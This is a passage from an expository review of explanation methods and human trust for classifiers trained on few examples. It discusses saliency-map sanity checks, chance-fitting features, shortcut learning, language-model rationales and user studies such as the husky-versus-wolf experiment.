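Later work disputes how much the tests reveal about the methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task affected the results. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, maps of two very different networks may look alike because there is nothing else to mark. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that randomising the later layers leaves much of a network's earlier processing in place, so even a good method's maps should change only partly. They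 also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can easily pass the tests. A method that fails may therefore still be useful, and passing is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. But neither criticism makes it safe to infer from a sensible heatmap that a network has learned something general.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A classifier can generalise well without plausible explanations. Suppose unhappy customers usually tell the story of what went wrong, while happy ones describe the food in the present tense. A classifier could then recognise complaints by words such as "was" and "then". If customers write this way at every branch and in every year, the classifier will generalise well. An annotator would mark none of those words, so a faithful explanation would get a plausibility score of zero.

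An explanation can be both plausible and faithful even when the classifier generalises poorly. A pizza chain's classifier might identify complaints by the word "cold". Any annotator would mark that word in a complaint about pizza, and an explanation that highlights it could score perfectly on both plausibility and faithfulness. But if the chain started selling lemonade, the classifier would label "lovely cold lemonade" as a complaint.

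## What the explanations of a model trained on few examples can show

A classifier trained on very few examples may rely on a pattern that exists only in its training data, because in a small sample some irrelevant features match the labels by chance. This differs from the case of the word "cold", which did signal a complaint until the chain started selling lemonade.

### Features that fit by chance

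The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the pizza chain has $n$ labelled reviews, some complaints and some praise, and describes each by yes-or-no features such as "mentions a weekday" or "has an even number of words". Suppose also that $m$ of these features are irrelevant, so each is an independent coin flip for every review. A feature fits perfectly if it is present in all the complaints and none of the praise, or the other way round. Two of the $2^n$ equally likely results of $n$ coin flips fit, so the chance for any one feature is $2/2^n = 2^{1-n}$. The chance that at least one of the $m$ features fits is

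$$1 - \bigl(1 - 2^{1-n}\bigr)^m.$$

The table assumes that there are 1,000 irrelevant features and one that really does separate complaints from praise, and that training picks at random among all the features that fit the training examples. The last column also assumes that a faithful explanation names the feature the classifier uses, and that the reader rejects nine in ten irrelevant features but never the real one.

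| Labelled examples | Irrelevant features that fit, on average | Chance that at least one fits | Chance that the classifier uses the real feature | Same chance, if the reader finds the feature sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | nearly 100% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 86% | 44% | 89% |
| 15 | 0.06 | 6% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten examples, the explanation is very useful. Judging by the labels alone, the classifier more likely than not relies on a coincidence, but a reader's approval of the explanation raises the chance that it relies on the real feature to 89%. With five examples, even a sensible explanation probably describes a coincidence, because about six irrelevant features that look sensible also fit the labels by luck. Each extra labelled example halves the number of coincidences, so a reader who can dismiss nine in ten irrelevant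 features helps about as much as three extra examples.

All of this depends on the explanation being faithful. If a method always produces a sensible explanation, whatever the classifier relies on, the reader will always approve, so their approval leaves the chances at 1.6% and 44%.

Real features are rarely independent coin flips, and neural networks combine many features instead of using one at random. They also have far more than 1,000 features available. With a million irrelevant features, the chance that at least one fits 20 examples is 85%, though ten more examples bring it back to 0.2%.

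The calculation also covers only luck. A thousand more reviews from the same months would not have removed the "Leeds" shortcut.

### What a small test rules out

With few labels, there is also little to test with. If a classifier gets all $k$ test examples right, the highest error rate $e$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-e)^k = 0.05.$$

For ten test examples, this gives an upper limit of 26% on the error rate, so a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time could plausibly get all ten right. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 60 test examples without an error, which would leave a chain that has only 60 labelled reviews with none for training.

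An explanation can't replace this test, because it doesn't give an error rate. A manager who knows that the classifier relies on "cold" still doesn't know how many complaints contain the word. But the test covers only reviews from the same source, so it would miss the "Leeds" shortcut, which a faithful explanation could reveal.

### Three ways to learn from few examples

The coincidence problem is worst when developers train a network from scratch. Its weights start out random, so it has to learn everything from the few examples.

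Developers more often start with a network already trained on a lot of other data. They can leave this network unchanged, use it to turn each input into a list of features, and fit a small model to those features. They can also put the labelled examples into the prompt of a large pre-trained model (the text and images it receives along with the question), without changing the model. A third option is fine-tuning, which adjusts the pre-trained network itself by continuing its training on the few examples.

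When a classifier is trained on few examples, most of its ability to generalise comes from earlier training. A network that has processed millions of photographs already represents beaks and fur in a usable form, so five new examples only need to indicate which of these features matter. An explanation that covers only the training on those five examples therefore leaves out most of what determines whether the classifier will work. When a large model learns from examples in its prompt, the fluent wording of its explanations also comes from earlier training. It can write a polished explanation after a single example, so the polish is not evidence of what it learned from that example.

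### Training from scratch, with and without reasons

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained small networks from scratch on 10 to 1,500 images. Some networks learned from reasons as well as labels, as in Resck and colleagues' work on hateful posts. In one task, the networks had to distinguish simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round heads. The reason for each label was a small square marking the tip of the triangle or part of the curve.

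The method alternates between two steps. In the first, the network learns from the labels as usual. In the second, it processes the full image and a copy with everything outside the marked square hidden, and an added layer learns to make the full image's features resemble those of the square.

Tao and Shokri also added a shortcut to some of the training images, a small extra square in the top left corner for foxes and the top right corner for cats. The table shows accuracy on test drawings without the extra squares, where guessing would give 50%.

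| Training images | Labels only | Labels and reasons | Labels only, shortcut planted | Labels and reasons, shortcut planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.4% | 75.0% | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| 100 | 62.1% | 79.9% | 57.0% | 72.7% |
| 500 | 75.4% | 87.4% | 61.1% | 69.8% |
| 1,000 | 83.7% | 90.3% | 60.1% | 72.8% |

More images helped a lot when there was no shortcut, as one would expect if the small samples had contained many misleading coincidences, but even 20 times as many made no difference when there was one. The reasons helped in every row, though networks that had them still lost 17 points to the shortcut at 1,000 images. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a network to use only the right reasons.

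Because heatmaps can be unfaithful, the researchers checked what the networks had learned by removing the bodies from the test drawings, leaving only the heads, which were triangles and circles. Networks trained on 50 drawings with reasons classified 77.2% of these correctly, compared with 58.7% for networks trained on labels alone. This is better evidence than a heatmap, since a network that ignored the heads would fail the test.

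Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers set up training. They tried nine combinations of learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for their own method and kept the best. For ordinary training, they report a single rate, ten times higher than the one they mostly used for their method. A high rate can make training unstable, and ordinary training's results did vary much more from run to run.

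One task used real photographs of two species of blue bird that differed mainly in beak size. With 60 training photographs, marking the beaks raised accuracy from 68.4% to 86.0%. Coloured squares planted as a shortcut in the training data did no harm in this task, so a classifier doesn't always learn such shortcuts.

Marking reasons can cost less than collecting more labels. Training on 50 drawings with both labels and reasons led to about the same accuracy as training on 500 with labels alone. Tao and Shokri quote prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a marked region, though an expert's time would cost more. At those prices, the 50 drawings would cost $2.40 and the 500 would cost $6.00.

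### When retrained classifiers disagree

Tao and Shokri also trained ten networks on the same 50 drawings. When the networks were trained with labels alone, pairs of them gave the same answer to a test drawing only 56% of the time on average. A faithful explanation of one network would have described one of many rules that fit the drawings, and another training run would probably have produced a different rule.

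Anyone with a small training set can train the classifier several times and check whether the versions agree, without needing more labels. If they disagree, the examples do not determine which rule to use, and a sensible explanation of one version is weak evidence about the task.

Agreement is less informative. The networks trained with reasons agreed 93% of the time but were only 75% accurate. With two categories, two networks disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, so the 7% disagreement accounts for only a small part of their errors. A typical pair must have made the same mistake on about 21% of the test drawings.

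### Pre-trained features and background sounds

Pre-training removes many coincidences, but a consistent shortcut can survive it. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) demonstrated this by mixing sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells. In one test, each category's new recordings had the same backgrounds as its labelled examples. In the other, the backgrounds changed, and a new recording could have a background that had accompanied a different category.

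The researchers combined four large pre-trained audio networks with a range of small models. The simplest small model averages the features of the five labelled examples in each category and assigns a new recording to the category with the nearest average. With CLAP, one of the four networks, its accuracy was 95.3% when the backgrounds matched and 87.0% when they changed. With the other three, its accuracy fell by 8 to 13 percentage points.

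Another small model, Proto-LP, also compares the new recordings with each other, and it lost less than three points with every network. With CLAP, the two models were about two points apart when the backgrounds matched but nearly nine when the backgrounds changed. A developer with a few dozen test recordings from one place couldn't have detected the first difference or predicted the second.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that extra examples can widen the gap in accuracy between tests with matching and changed backgrounds. They tested small networks they had trained on other categories of sound from the same benchmark. For one network, with the nearest-average method, changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with one labelled example per category and by 10.8 points with five. The extra examples raised accuracy in both tests, but more when the backgrounds matched. They suggest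 that the extra examples may have reinforced the network's reliance on the background.

Testers can easily miss such a shortcut in photographs too. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (2024) points out that standard tests draw the labelled examples and the test images at random from the same collection. Classifiers that rely on a shortcut therefore have an unfair advantage if it holds for most of that collection.

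Neither of these studies tested explanations, but the recordings would make some explanations hard to interpret. The cough and the bells overlap in time and often in pitch, so a heatmap that marks a particular second doesn't show which sound mattered. Presenting similar examples may work better. With only five per category, a user can listen to them all and notice that every cough has bells behind it, which would be impractical with 5,000 recordings. The user still can't inspect the data from the earlier training.

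### Written reasons from a few examples

Before 2021, a model usually needed thousands of human-written explanations to learn to write its own. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pre-trained language models on only 48 labelled examples, each with a human-written explanation. They also put between 28 and 45 of the examples into the prompt of a version of GPT-3, a much larger model.

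The table below lists the four tasks. Crowd workers rated whether each explanation justified the answer, and the researchers converted the ratings to a plausibility score from 0 to 100. "3B" refers to the largest fine-tuned models, which have about three billion adjustable numbers, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

| Task | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, GPT-3 | Plausibility, 3B | Plausibility, GPT-3 | Plausibility, human-written |
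|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 87.4% | 65.4% | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Common-sense questions | 65.9% | 60.6% | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Which sentence is nonsense? | 89.0% | 74.0% | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| Is a post offensive? | 71.7% | 74.2% | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 78.5% | 68.6% | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

GPT-3 wrote more plausible explanations on average but was ten points less accurate. Anyone who chose between the two models by their explanations would have picked the less accurate classifier on three of the four tasks, although the difference in plausibility on the first task is too small to be meaningful. But among the fine-tuned models, larger ones were both more accurate and more plausible.

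For every harmless post, the models had learned to write that it did not imply anything offensive, and raters almost always accepted this explanation. For offensive posts alone, the scores were 33.8 for the 3B model and 52.6 for GPT-3.

The raters saw only explanations of correct answers, so these scores can't show whether wrong answers came with convincing reasons. In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) used the same four tasks but included wrong answers. People judged 350 explanations per task from a fine-tuned model. On every task, answers with plausible explanations were much more likely to be correct than those with implausible ones.

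One of the exceptions was a question about a man who needed to catch a flight but stayed on an object made for people to relax in. The correct answer was "bed", but the model answered "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in. The explanation is true and supports the answer, so nothing in it suggests to the reader that the answer is wrong.

The findings of Chen and colleagues don't contradict the comparison with GPT-3. A model's explanations may be less plausible when its answer is wrong, which helps a user decide which of its answers to doubt. But models also differ in how well they write, so a weaker classifier can still produce more plausible explanations overall than a stronger one. Someone choosing between two classifiers would need to allow for this difference in writing ability.

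### Checking the facts in an explanation

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) examines two properties of written explanations separately. An explanation is consistent if the answer follows from it, a property the paper compares to plausibility. An explanation is factual if its claims match the text the model received.

One test used short generated texts made up of simple statements, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", with questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The model, an early version of InstructGPT, had 16 solved examples in its prompt and gave its answer before its explanation. Its answers were right 54.8% of the time. Its explanations were consistent in 95.2% of cases but factual in only 51.6%.

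In 89.6% of cases, either the explanation was factual and the answer was right, or neither was. Consistency matched correctness in only 57.2% of cases, because nearly all the explanations were consistent and nearly half the answers were wrong. A reader could have caught most of the errors by checking the two statements against the text, but would have learned almost nothing by asking only whether the reason supported the answer.

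When the model wrote the explanation before the answer, factuality became a weaker sign (66.5%) and consistency a slightly stronger one (68.8%). The model sometimes picked out true statements but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a reader had to check both the facts and the reasoning.

These models are old, and a stronger one in the same study made fewer factual errors. The check also requires a text to compare the explanation with. A reader can find out from the text whether Danielle is a student, but can't tell from a photograph whether a bird's bill is typical of its species.

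### Images in a prompt

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of image classification using four models that accept both text and images: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. The images came from four standard collections and showed everyday objects, flowers, pet breeds and textures. Each prompt covered two, three or four categories, with one or five labelled images per category, followed by a new image to classify.

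The models answered without an explanation or with one of four kinds:

- a short explanation in prose
- a list of visible features
- a list of features with if-then rules for each category
- statements in a formal logic

Another language model, GPT-5 mini, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. These included comprehensibility, meaning that a non-expert could read the explanation easily, and discriminativeness, meaning that the explanation named features that distinguish the chosen category from the other available categories.

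| Explanation | Accuracy | Comprehensibility | Discriminativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | – | – |
| Prose | 93.6% | 4.95 | 3.69 |
| Features | 93.1% | 4.99 | 3.62 |
| Features and rules | 92.3% | 4.92 | 3.91 |
| Formal logic | 90.1% | 3.97 | 3.10 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy that explaining is harder than predicting alone. Their data support this mainly for formal logic and mainly for one model, Qwen, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% without an explanation to 83.0% with formal logic. The other three models' accuracy fell by less than one point on average. Asking for a reason in prose barely lowered accuracy.

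The scores are more useful for judging what an explanation reveals. Comprehensibility was so close to its maximum in the first three formats that it could hardly distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Discriminativeness varied more, and it was higher when the answer was right. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30 to 0.35 in the first three formats and 0.21 for formal logic. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.)

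The correlation of 0.35 corresponds roughly to a difference of more than one standard deviation between the scores for right and wrong answers. The correlation is low partly because only about 7% of the answers were wrong. More accurate models also tended to get higher scores, but the models differed too little in accuracy for this to explain most of the correlation.

In the prose format, logical coherence correlated just as strongly with correctness (0.36), even though its average score was 4.84. The few incoherent explanations must therefore have accompanied wrong answers disproportionately often. For formal logic, coherence did not correlate significantly with correctness.

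Training on five labelled images per category instead of one raised accuracy by 7.0 points, from about 89% to 96%, and discriminativeness by 0.26, the largest gain for any of the nine qualities. Going from two categories to four lowered accuracy and reduced discriminativeness from 3.86 to 3.40, but didn't significantly change any other quality. So when the task got harder, the explanations named fewer distinguishing features but remained about as easy to read.

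This supports a simple test, in which users ask whether the stated features would rule out the other categories. For example, "It has yellow feathers" doesn't distinguish a grosbeak from a goldfinch, however clearly the model puts it. But lay people may not be able to apply the test as well as the judge, GPT-5 mini, which can probably recognise many flowers and dog breeds itself. Its instructions were to ignore whether the answer was correct, but it may still have marked down some explanations because it could tell that the answer was wrong.

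Three of the researchers scored 192 of the explanations to check the judge's scores, and no lay people took part. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and theirs was 0.73 for comprehensibility and 0.66 for discriminativeness. The researchers' screen showed the predicted category in green if it was right and red if wrong. This may have influenced their scores, so the check can't rule out that wrong predictions affected the judge's scores.

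None of the nine qualities measures faithfulness. The judge could check whether a flower had five petals, but not whether the model had used the petals to identify it. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues note that a model can name the right species while getting the number of petals wrong.

The models had also learned a great deal before they received the labelled images. With one image for each of two categories, they were correct about 93% of the time. In the coin-flip illustration, half of all irrelevant features fit two examples perfectly, so the models could not have identified the right features from two images alone. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues instructed the models not to use outside knowledge, but acknowledge that they can't tell what a model learned from the images apart from what it already knew.

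A model that learned what pugs look like in earlier training can list a pug's distinguishing features without any examples. A factory with an unusual task, such as sorting parts by its own private standard, can't count on the model having learned that standard, but the model may describe the parts just as fluently. One way to check whether the model is using the labelled examples is to swap the two category names in them. If the model's answers don't swap too, it isn't following the examples.

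## How people judge a model trained on few examples

People judging a classifier trained on little data can look at some of its predictions, explanations of those predictions, and a description of the data. Researchers have tested how people respond to each, though mostly with small groups and often with students who already knew some machine learning.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues used only 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked the photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photograph through an early layer of Google's pre-trained Inception network and fitted a small model to its output. Early layers respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, which probably made snow easier to learn than the shape of a muzzle. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted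 "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten new photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent readers decided by majority whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

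Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow, though all of them also suggested other patterns. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow and were much more certain about it.

The drop in trust is unlikely to be due to chance. If nobody started trusting the classifier on the second look, seven people stopped trusting it, and seven changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 64. A more serious problem is that no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The second look gave everyone more time to notice that both errors involved snow, and being asked the same question again can make people think their first answer was wrong.

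Students' distrust of the classifier did not always depend on spotting the flaw. At first, 17 students distrusted it but only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five had some other reason, such as its two errors in ten photographs. After the explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. These add up to 28, so at least one of the 27 students recognised the reliance on snow and still trusted the classifier.

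Nobody in the experiment judged a good classifier, so the explanations may have helped the students recognise a bad one, or made them more suspicious of any classifier, as the heatmaps in the Bayesian Teaching experiment seemed to do.

The flaw was also unusually easy to recognise, because Ribeiro and colleagues had planted it in every training photograph and it was something as simple as snow. The coincidences that mislead a classifier trained on few examples can be much harder to see. If the wolves in a small training set had slightly darker ears, a heatmap would mark the ears and look sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues chose students with machine learning training because the task required some familiarity with shortcuts and generalisation, so lay people might not have drawn the same conclusion even about snow.

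### Watching a classifier learn

People sometimes see a classifier improve as it receives labels. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, asked 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course to judge such a classifier. It sorted tiny pictures made of nine black or white squares. The researchers told the students the correct rule, that a picture is positive if both top corners are white.

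The students saw three scripted sessions of five rounds each. In every round, the system predicted a label for a picture and then was given the correct label. It was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. Only the explanations differed between sessions. One session had no explanations. In another, the explanations marked the two squares that mattered most to the prediction, and from the fourth round these were the two top corners. In the third, the marks never settled on the corners.

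The table shows how many of the 17 students answered yes to each question.

| | No explanations | Explanations settled on the right rule | Explanations did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify pictures correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to test it on ten more pictures? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Good explanations persuaded only two more students that the system classified pictures correctly, while bad ones dissuaded six. The explanations had a larger effect on whether students believed the system had learned the rule.

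The students were right to doubt the system when the explanations marked the wrong squares. Suppose every square is equally likely to be black or white, and a classifier answers "positive" when two particular squares other than the top corners are both white. It agrees with the correct rule on 62.5% of pictures, since 1/16 are positive under both rules and 9/16 are negative under both. It would get two pictures right 39% of the time, and a classifier that always answered "negative" would do so 56% of the time. Two correct predictions are therefore very weak evidence, yet 11 students accepted the system on that basis when they had no explanations.

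However, the students only had to check whether the marks matched a rule they already knew. People who train a classifier to recognise birds have no such rule. If they did, they could program it directly. The same students also saw all three sessions, so anyone who had just watched the explanations settle on the corners would have noticed more easily when the explanations in a later session did not.

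*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) compared people's trust in a classifier at an early and a later stage of training. In active learning, a system asks a person to label the examples it is least sure about. Some participants only supplied labels, some also saw the classifier's predictions, and others saw predictions with explanations. Those who saw explanations were less willing than the other two groups to trust the early classifier in real use, but their trust was higher for the later one. Showing predictions without explanations did not have this effect.

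Between the two stages, trust changed by 0.70 points more on the rating scale for people with explanations than for people who only supplied labels. This estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.31), and the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

In the same experiment, among participants who only supplied labels, those without experience of AI had exceptionally high trust in the classifier, although their ratings varied a lot. The researchers call this trust "blind", and these participants had seen none of the classifier's predictions. Lay people may therefore trust a classifier before they have evidence that it works.

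Teso and Kersting suggest that developers should turn explanations on only after several rounds of labelling. Early explanations can be arbitrarily bad, and they may draw the person's attention to irrelevant parts of an example. Delaying them might produce better labels, but it would also hide the evidence that made people in the other experiment wary of an early classifier. Nor would a delay help someone who will never have more than ten labels, because early explanations are the only ones available to them.

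Predictions alone are also a poor guide to a model trained by active learning. As Teso and Kersting point out, the system requests labels for examples it is likely to get wrong. A person who watches it learn therefore sees more errors than it would make on ordinary inputs, and may underestimate it.

### What people make of the training data

In the Vancouver interviews, Jin and colleagues found that some participants linked the size of a training dataset to the system's accuracy and to their own trust. One said that the larger the database gets, "the more experienced AI would be". Another felt more confident that "they've got enough data" when the system gave a narrow range for its prediction. But a model can give a narrow range and still be wrong.

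Comparing training data to experience is partly right, but more examples don't remove a shortcut that appears in all of them. The size of the dataset is also ambiguous if the classifier uses a pre-trained network. A developer could truthfully say that the same bird classifier was trained on ten photographs or on ten million, depending on whether they count the earlier training. Someone who hears only the larger number won't know how little evidence the classifier had about the new task.

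Jin and colleagues gave participants a card about the dataset that showed how the outcomes in the training data were distributed. Even after the researchers explained the card, some participants thought its curve showed how a feature affected the prediction.

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested fuller descriptions of training data, written as questions and answers. These covered how the developers had collected and labelled the data, which groups of people it included, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. Of the 17 people interviewed in a first round, 16 thought such a description could affect their trust in a system.

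In a second study, 27 people read descriptions of the data behind four imaginary systems. Nine had experience of machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering but no such experience, and ten had neither. The data for a system that recommended bail decisions and for one that recognised facial expressions had obvious flaws, including small samples, unbalanced groups and a history of problems. The data for a university admissions system and for one that identified speakers were fairly balanced.

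People trusted the systems less when the data were flawed. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with flawed data. The lower figure is still above the scale's midpoint of 24, so people didn't reject the flawed systems outright. Across all four systems, the median was 28 for beginners and 31.5 for people with machine learning experience. This difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only eight to ten people, so only a large difference would have been significant.

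The beginners' interviews also suggest that they could use the descriptions. Only one participant reported any difficulty, which was with English, although some of the experts worried that people without training wouldn't understand the descriptions. One beginner looked at the sample size first, because "nothing else really matters unless you have a good amount of data", and gave 100 people as an example of too few.

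The ratings can't show how much sample size mattered, because the small samples always came with other flaws. The flawed data also always belonged to the same two systems, so people might have trusted a bail recommendation program less than a speaker identification program regardless of the data.

Some reactions had little to do with the quality of the data. Five of the 27 participants said that the mere presence of a description increased their trust, because it showed that the organisation was being open. A beginner disagreed: "just being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". Another participant had imagined a clever algorithm processing the data, and lost confidence on learning that crowd workers had helped. Developers routinely use crowd workers for this, so it was not a good reason to trust the system less.

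The amount of detail can also affect trust. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared short and detailed descriptions in a study with 32 people. Participants who read the detailed descriptions reported more trust and felt they understood the system better. They preferred the detailed versions, although these took more mental effort to read. Revealing the information only on request didn't reliably reduce that effort.

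The short and detailed versions had the same core content, so the increase in trust did not come from better data. The detail may have answered reasonable questions, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved. But a developer could raise people's trust in a classifier trained on ten photographs by describing those photographs at length.

Anik and Bunt have interpreted these results in two ways. The study's abstract recommends embracing detail because participants valued completeness. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, however, Anik and Bunt (2026) warn that detailed descriptions may make people overestimate their understanding, as people do with zips and can openers. They had tried to test understanding by asking participants to name a system's strengths and weaknesses, but the answers were hard to mark because people drew different, defensible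 conclusions from the same description. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed descriptions and skipped others, which may have confirmed their first impressions. The short descriptions sometimes left people doubtful, which would be appropriate if the data were limited.

### Explaining a classifier's limits

A developer could also tell people directly where a classifier is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants judged a classifier's predictions about whether skin lesions were melanomas. For each of 15 lesions, they saw a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which measured how closely the classifier's processing of the image matched its processing of similar training images.

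The researchers gave five groups of participants different introductions to the system. One group saw no example predictions. Others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the prediction a lot.

This warning about a serious weakness seems to have made little difference to trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who received it trusted individual predictions at 0.73 on average, which was not significantly different from the 0.71 for people who saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. People who saw no examples had significantly lower trust, at 0.67, and also gave a significantly lower estimate of the classifier's accuracy, at 0.69 compared with 0.75 for those who were warned. The warning may not have caused these two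 differences, because the group that received it had also seen two examples.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the lesions people happened to see mattered more than the introduction. They had prepared five sets of 15 lesions, and the classifier performed better on some sets than on others. They measured how far each person's trust was from the classifier's performance, such as its accuracy, on the set that person saw. The choice of set accounted for about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction added about 3%.

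Part of that difference comes from how they measured it. If everyone's trust were 0.70, the distance would be zero for a set on which the classifier was 70% accurate and 0.10 for one on which it was 80% accurate. The choice of set would then explain all the variation in distance, even if nobody had noticed any difference between the sets. For the trust ratings themselves, the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%, so the two had similar effects.

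Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that people became better at judging the classifier as they saw more cases. This isn't surprising, because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. Someone without medical training could see that a prediction had a low reliability score, but not that it was wrong. Users of a classifier trained on few examples are in much the same position if they can't check its answers themselves.

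### Intuitions about small samples

Even people who know the size of a sample may expect too much from it. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked 84 people, most of them research psychologists, to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result. The respondents then estimated the chance that ten more people, analysed separately, would also produce one. Their median estimate was 85%, but the correct answer is slightly under 50%.

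The first result in their example was 2.23 standard errors from zero. A group half the size gives a less precise estimate, so if the true effect equals the first estimate, the expected result is 2.23/√2, or about 1.58 standard errors. The new group needs about 1.64 for a significant result in the test specified in the question, so it is slightly more likely to fall short than to succeed.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small random sample to resemble the population closely. Their respondents used statistics in their work and knew both sample sizes, so stating the sample size is not enough to correct the mistake. The beginner who distrusted a sample of 100 people knew that small samples are less reliable, but most people probably have little sense of how much less.

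Users of a classifier trained on few examples often have to rely on two small samples: the training examples and the handful of predictions they have seen. If the ten photographs of huskies and wolves had been a random sample, eight correct predictions would have been compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from 44% to 97%. An explanation could make people even less cautious, because it makes a few examples look like a rule. Five photographs of wolves with their muzzles highlighted may feel like proof that the classifier has learned what a wolf looks like. This is a guess based on the psychologists' answers to a question that didn't involve classifiers or explanations.

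### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary only the number of training examples and measure how much lay people trust the classifier. The active learning experiment came closest, but a later classifier normally differs from an early one in accuracy as well as number of labels. Anik and Bunt's small samples had other flaws.

A new experiment could start by testing whether people pay attention to the number of training examples. Researchers would train one classifier on 10 photographs and another on 1,000, and show participants only new photographs on which the two gave the same answers and nearly identical heatmaps. They would tell half of the participants that the classifier had 10 training examples and the other half that it had 1,000. Within each half, some people would see the heatmaps and others only the predictions. The groups would then differ only in the number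 they were told and whether they saw heatmaps, and the researchers would not have to lie to them.

Participants would estimate how many of 100 photographs from a new source the classifier would label correctly, and receive a bonus for accurate estimates. They would also decide whether to use the classifier as it was or pay for more labels. If explanations make people forget how small the training set is, its size should affect their answers less when they see heatmaps.

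This would take far more participants than most of the studies described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 175 people in each. Here they would compare the effect of the number when heatmaps are shown with its effect when they are not. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between those effects, they would need about 350 people in each of the four groups. The total of 1,400 is only about 250 more than the number of crowd workers who took part in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (1,150).

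The researchers would still not know whether people's trust was warranted, because they would have chosen photographs on which the two classifiers agreed. To find out, they could draw 50 random training sets of each size, train a classifier on each set, and measure its accuracy on photographs from a new source. They would need many classifiers because one set of ten photographs may be unusually good or bad by chance. They should not select classifiers of equal accuracy, because the number of examples would then be irrelevant and people would be right to ignore it.

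Each participant would judge several of these classifiers, with or without explanations. Useful explanations would raise people's estimates for the classifiers that generalise well and lower them for the rest, even among classifiers trained on the same number of examples.

Another group could see all ten training photographs instead of heatmaps, which might work better when the problem is visible in the data. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study saw the ten test photographs, but they would have seen snow behind every wolf if they had been given a page with the 20 training photographs.
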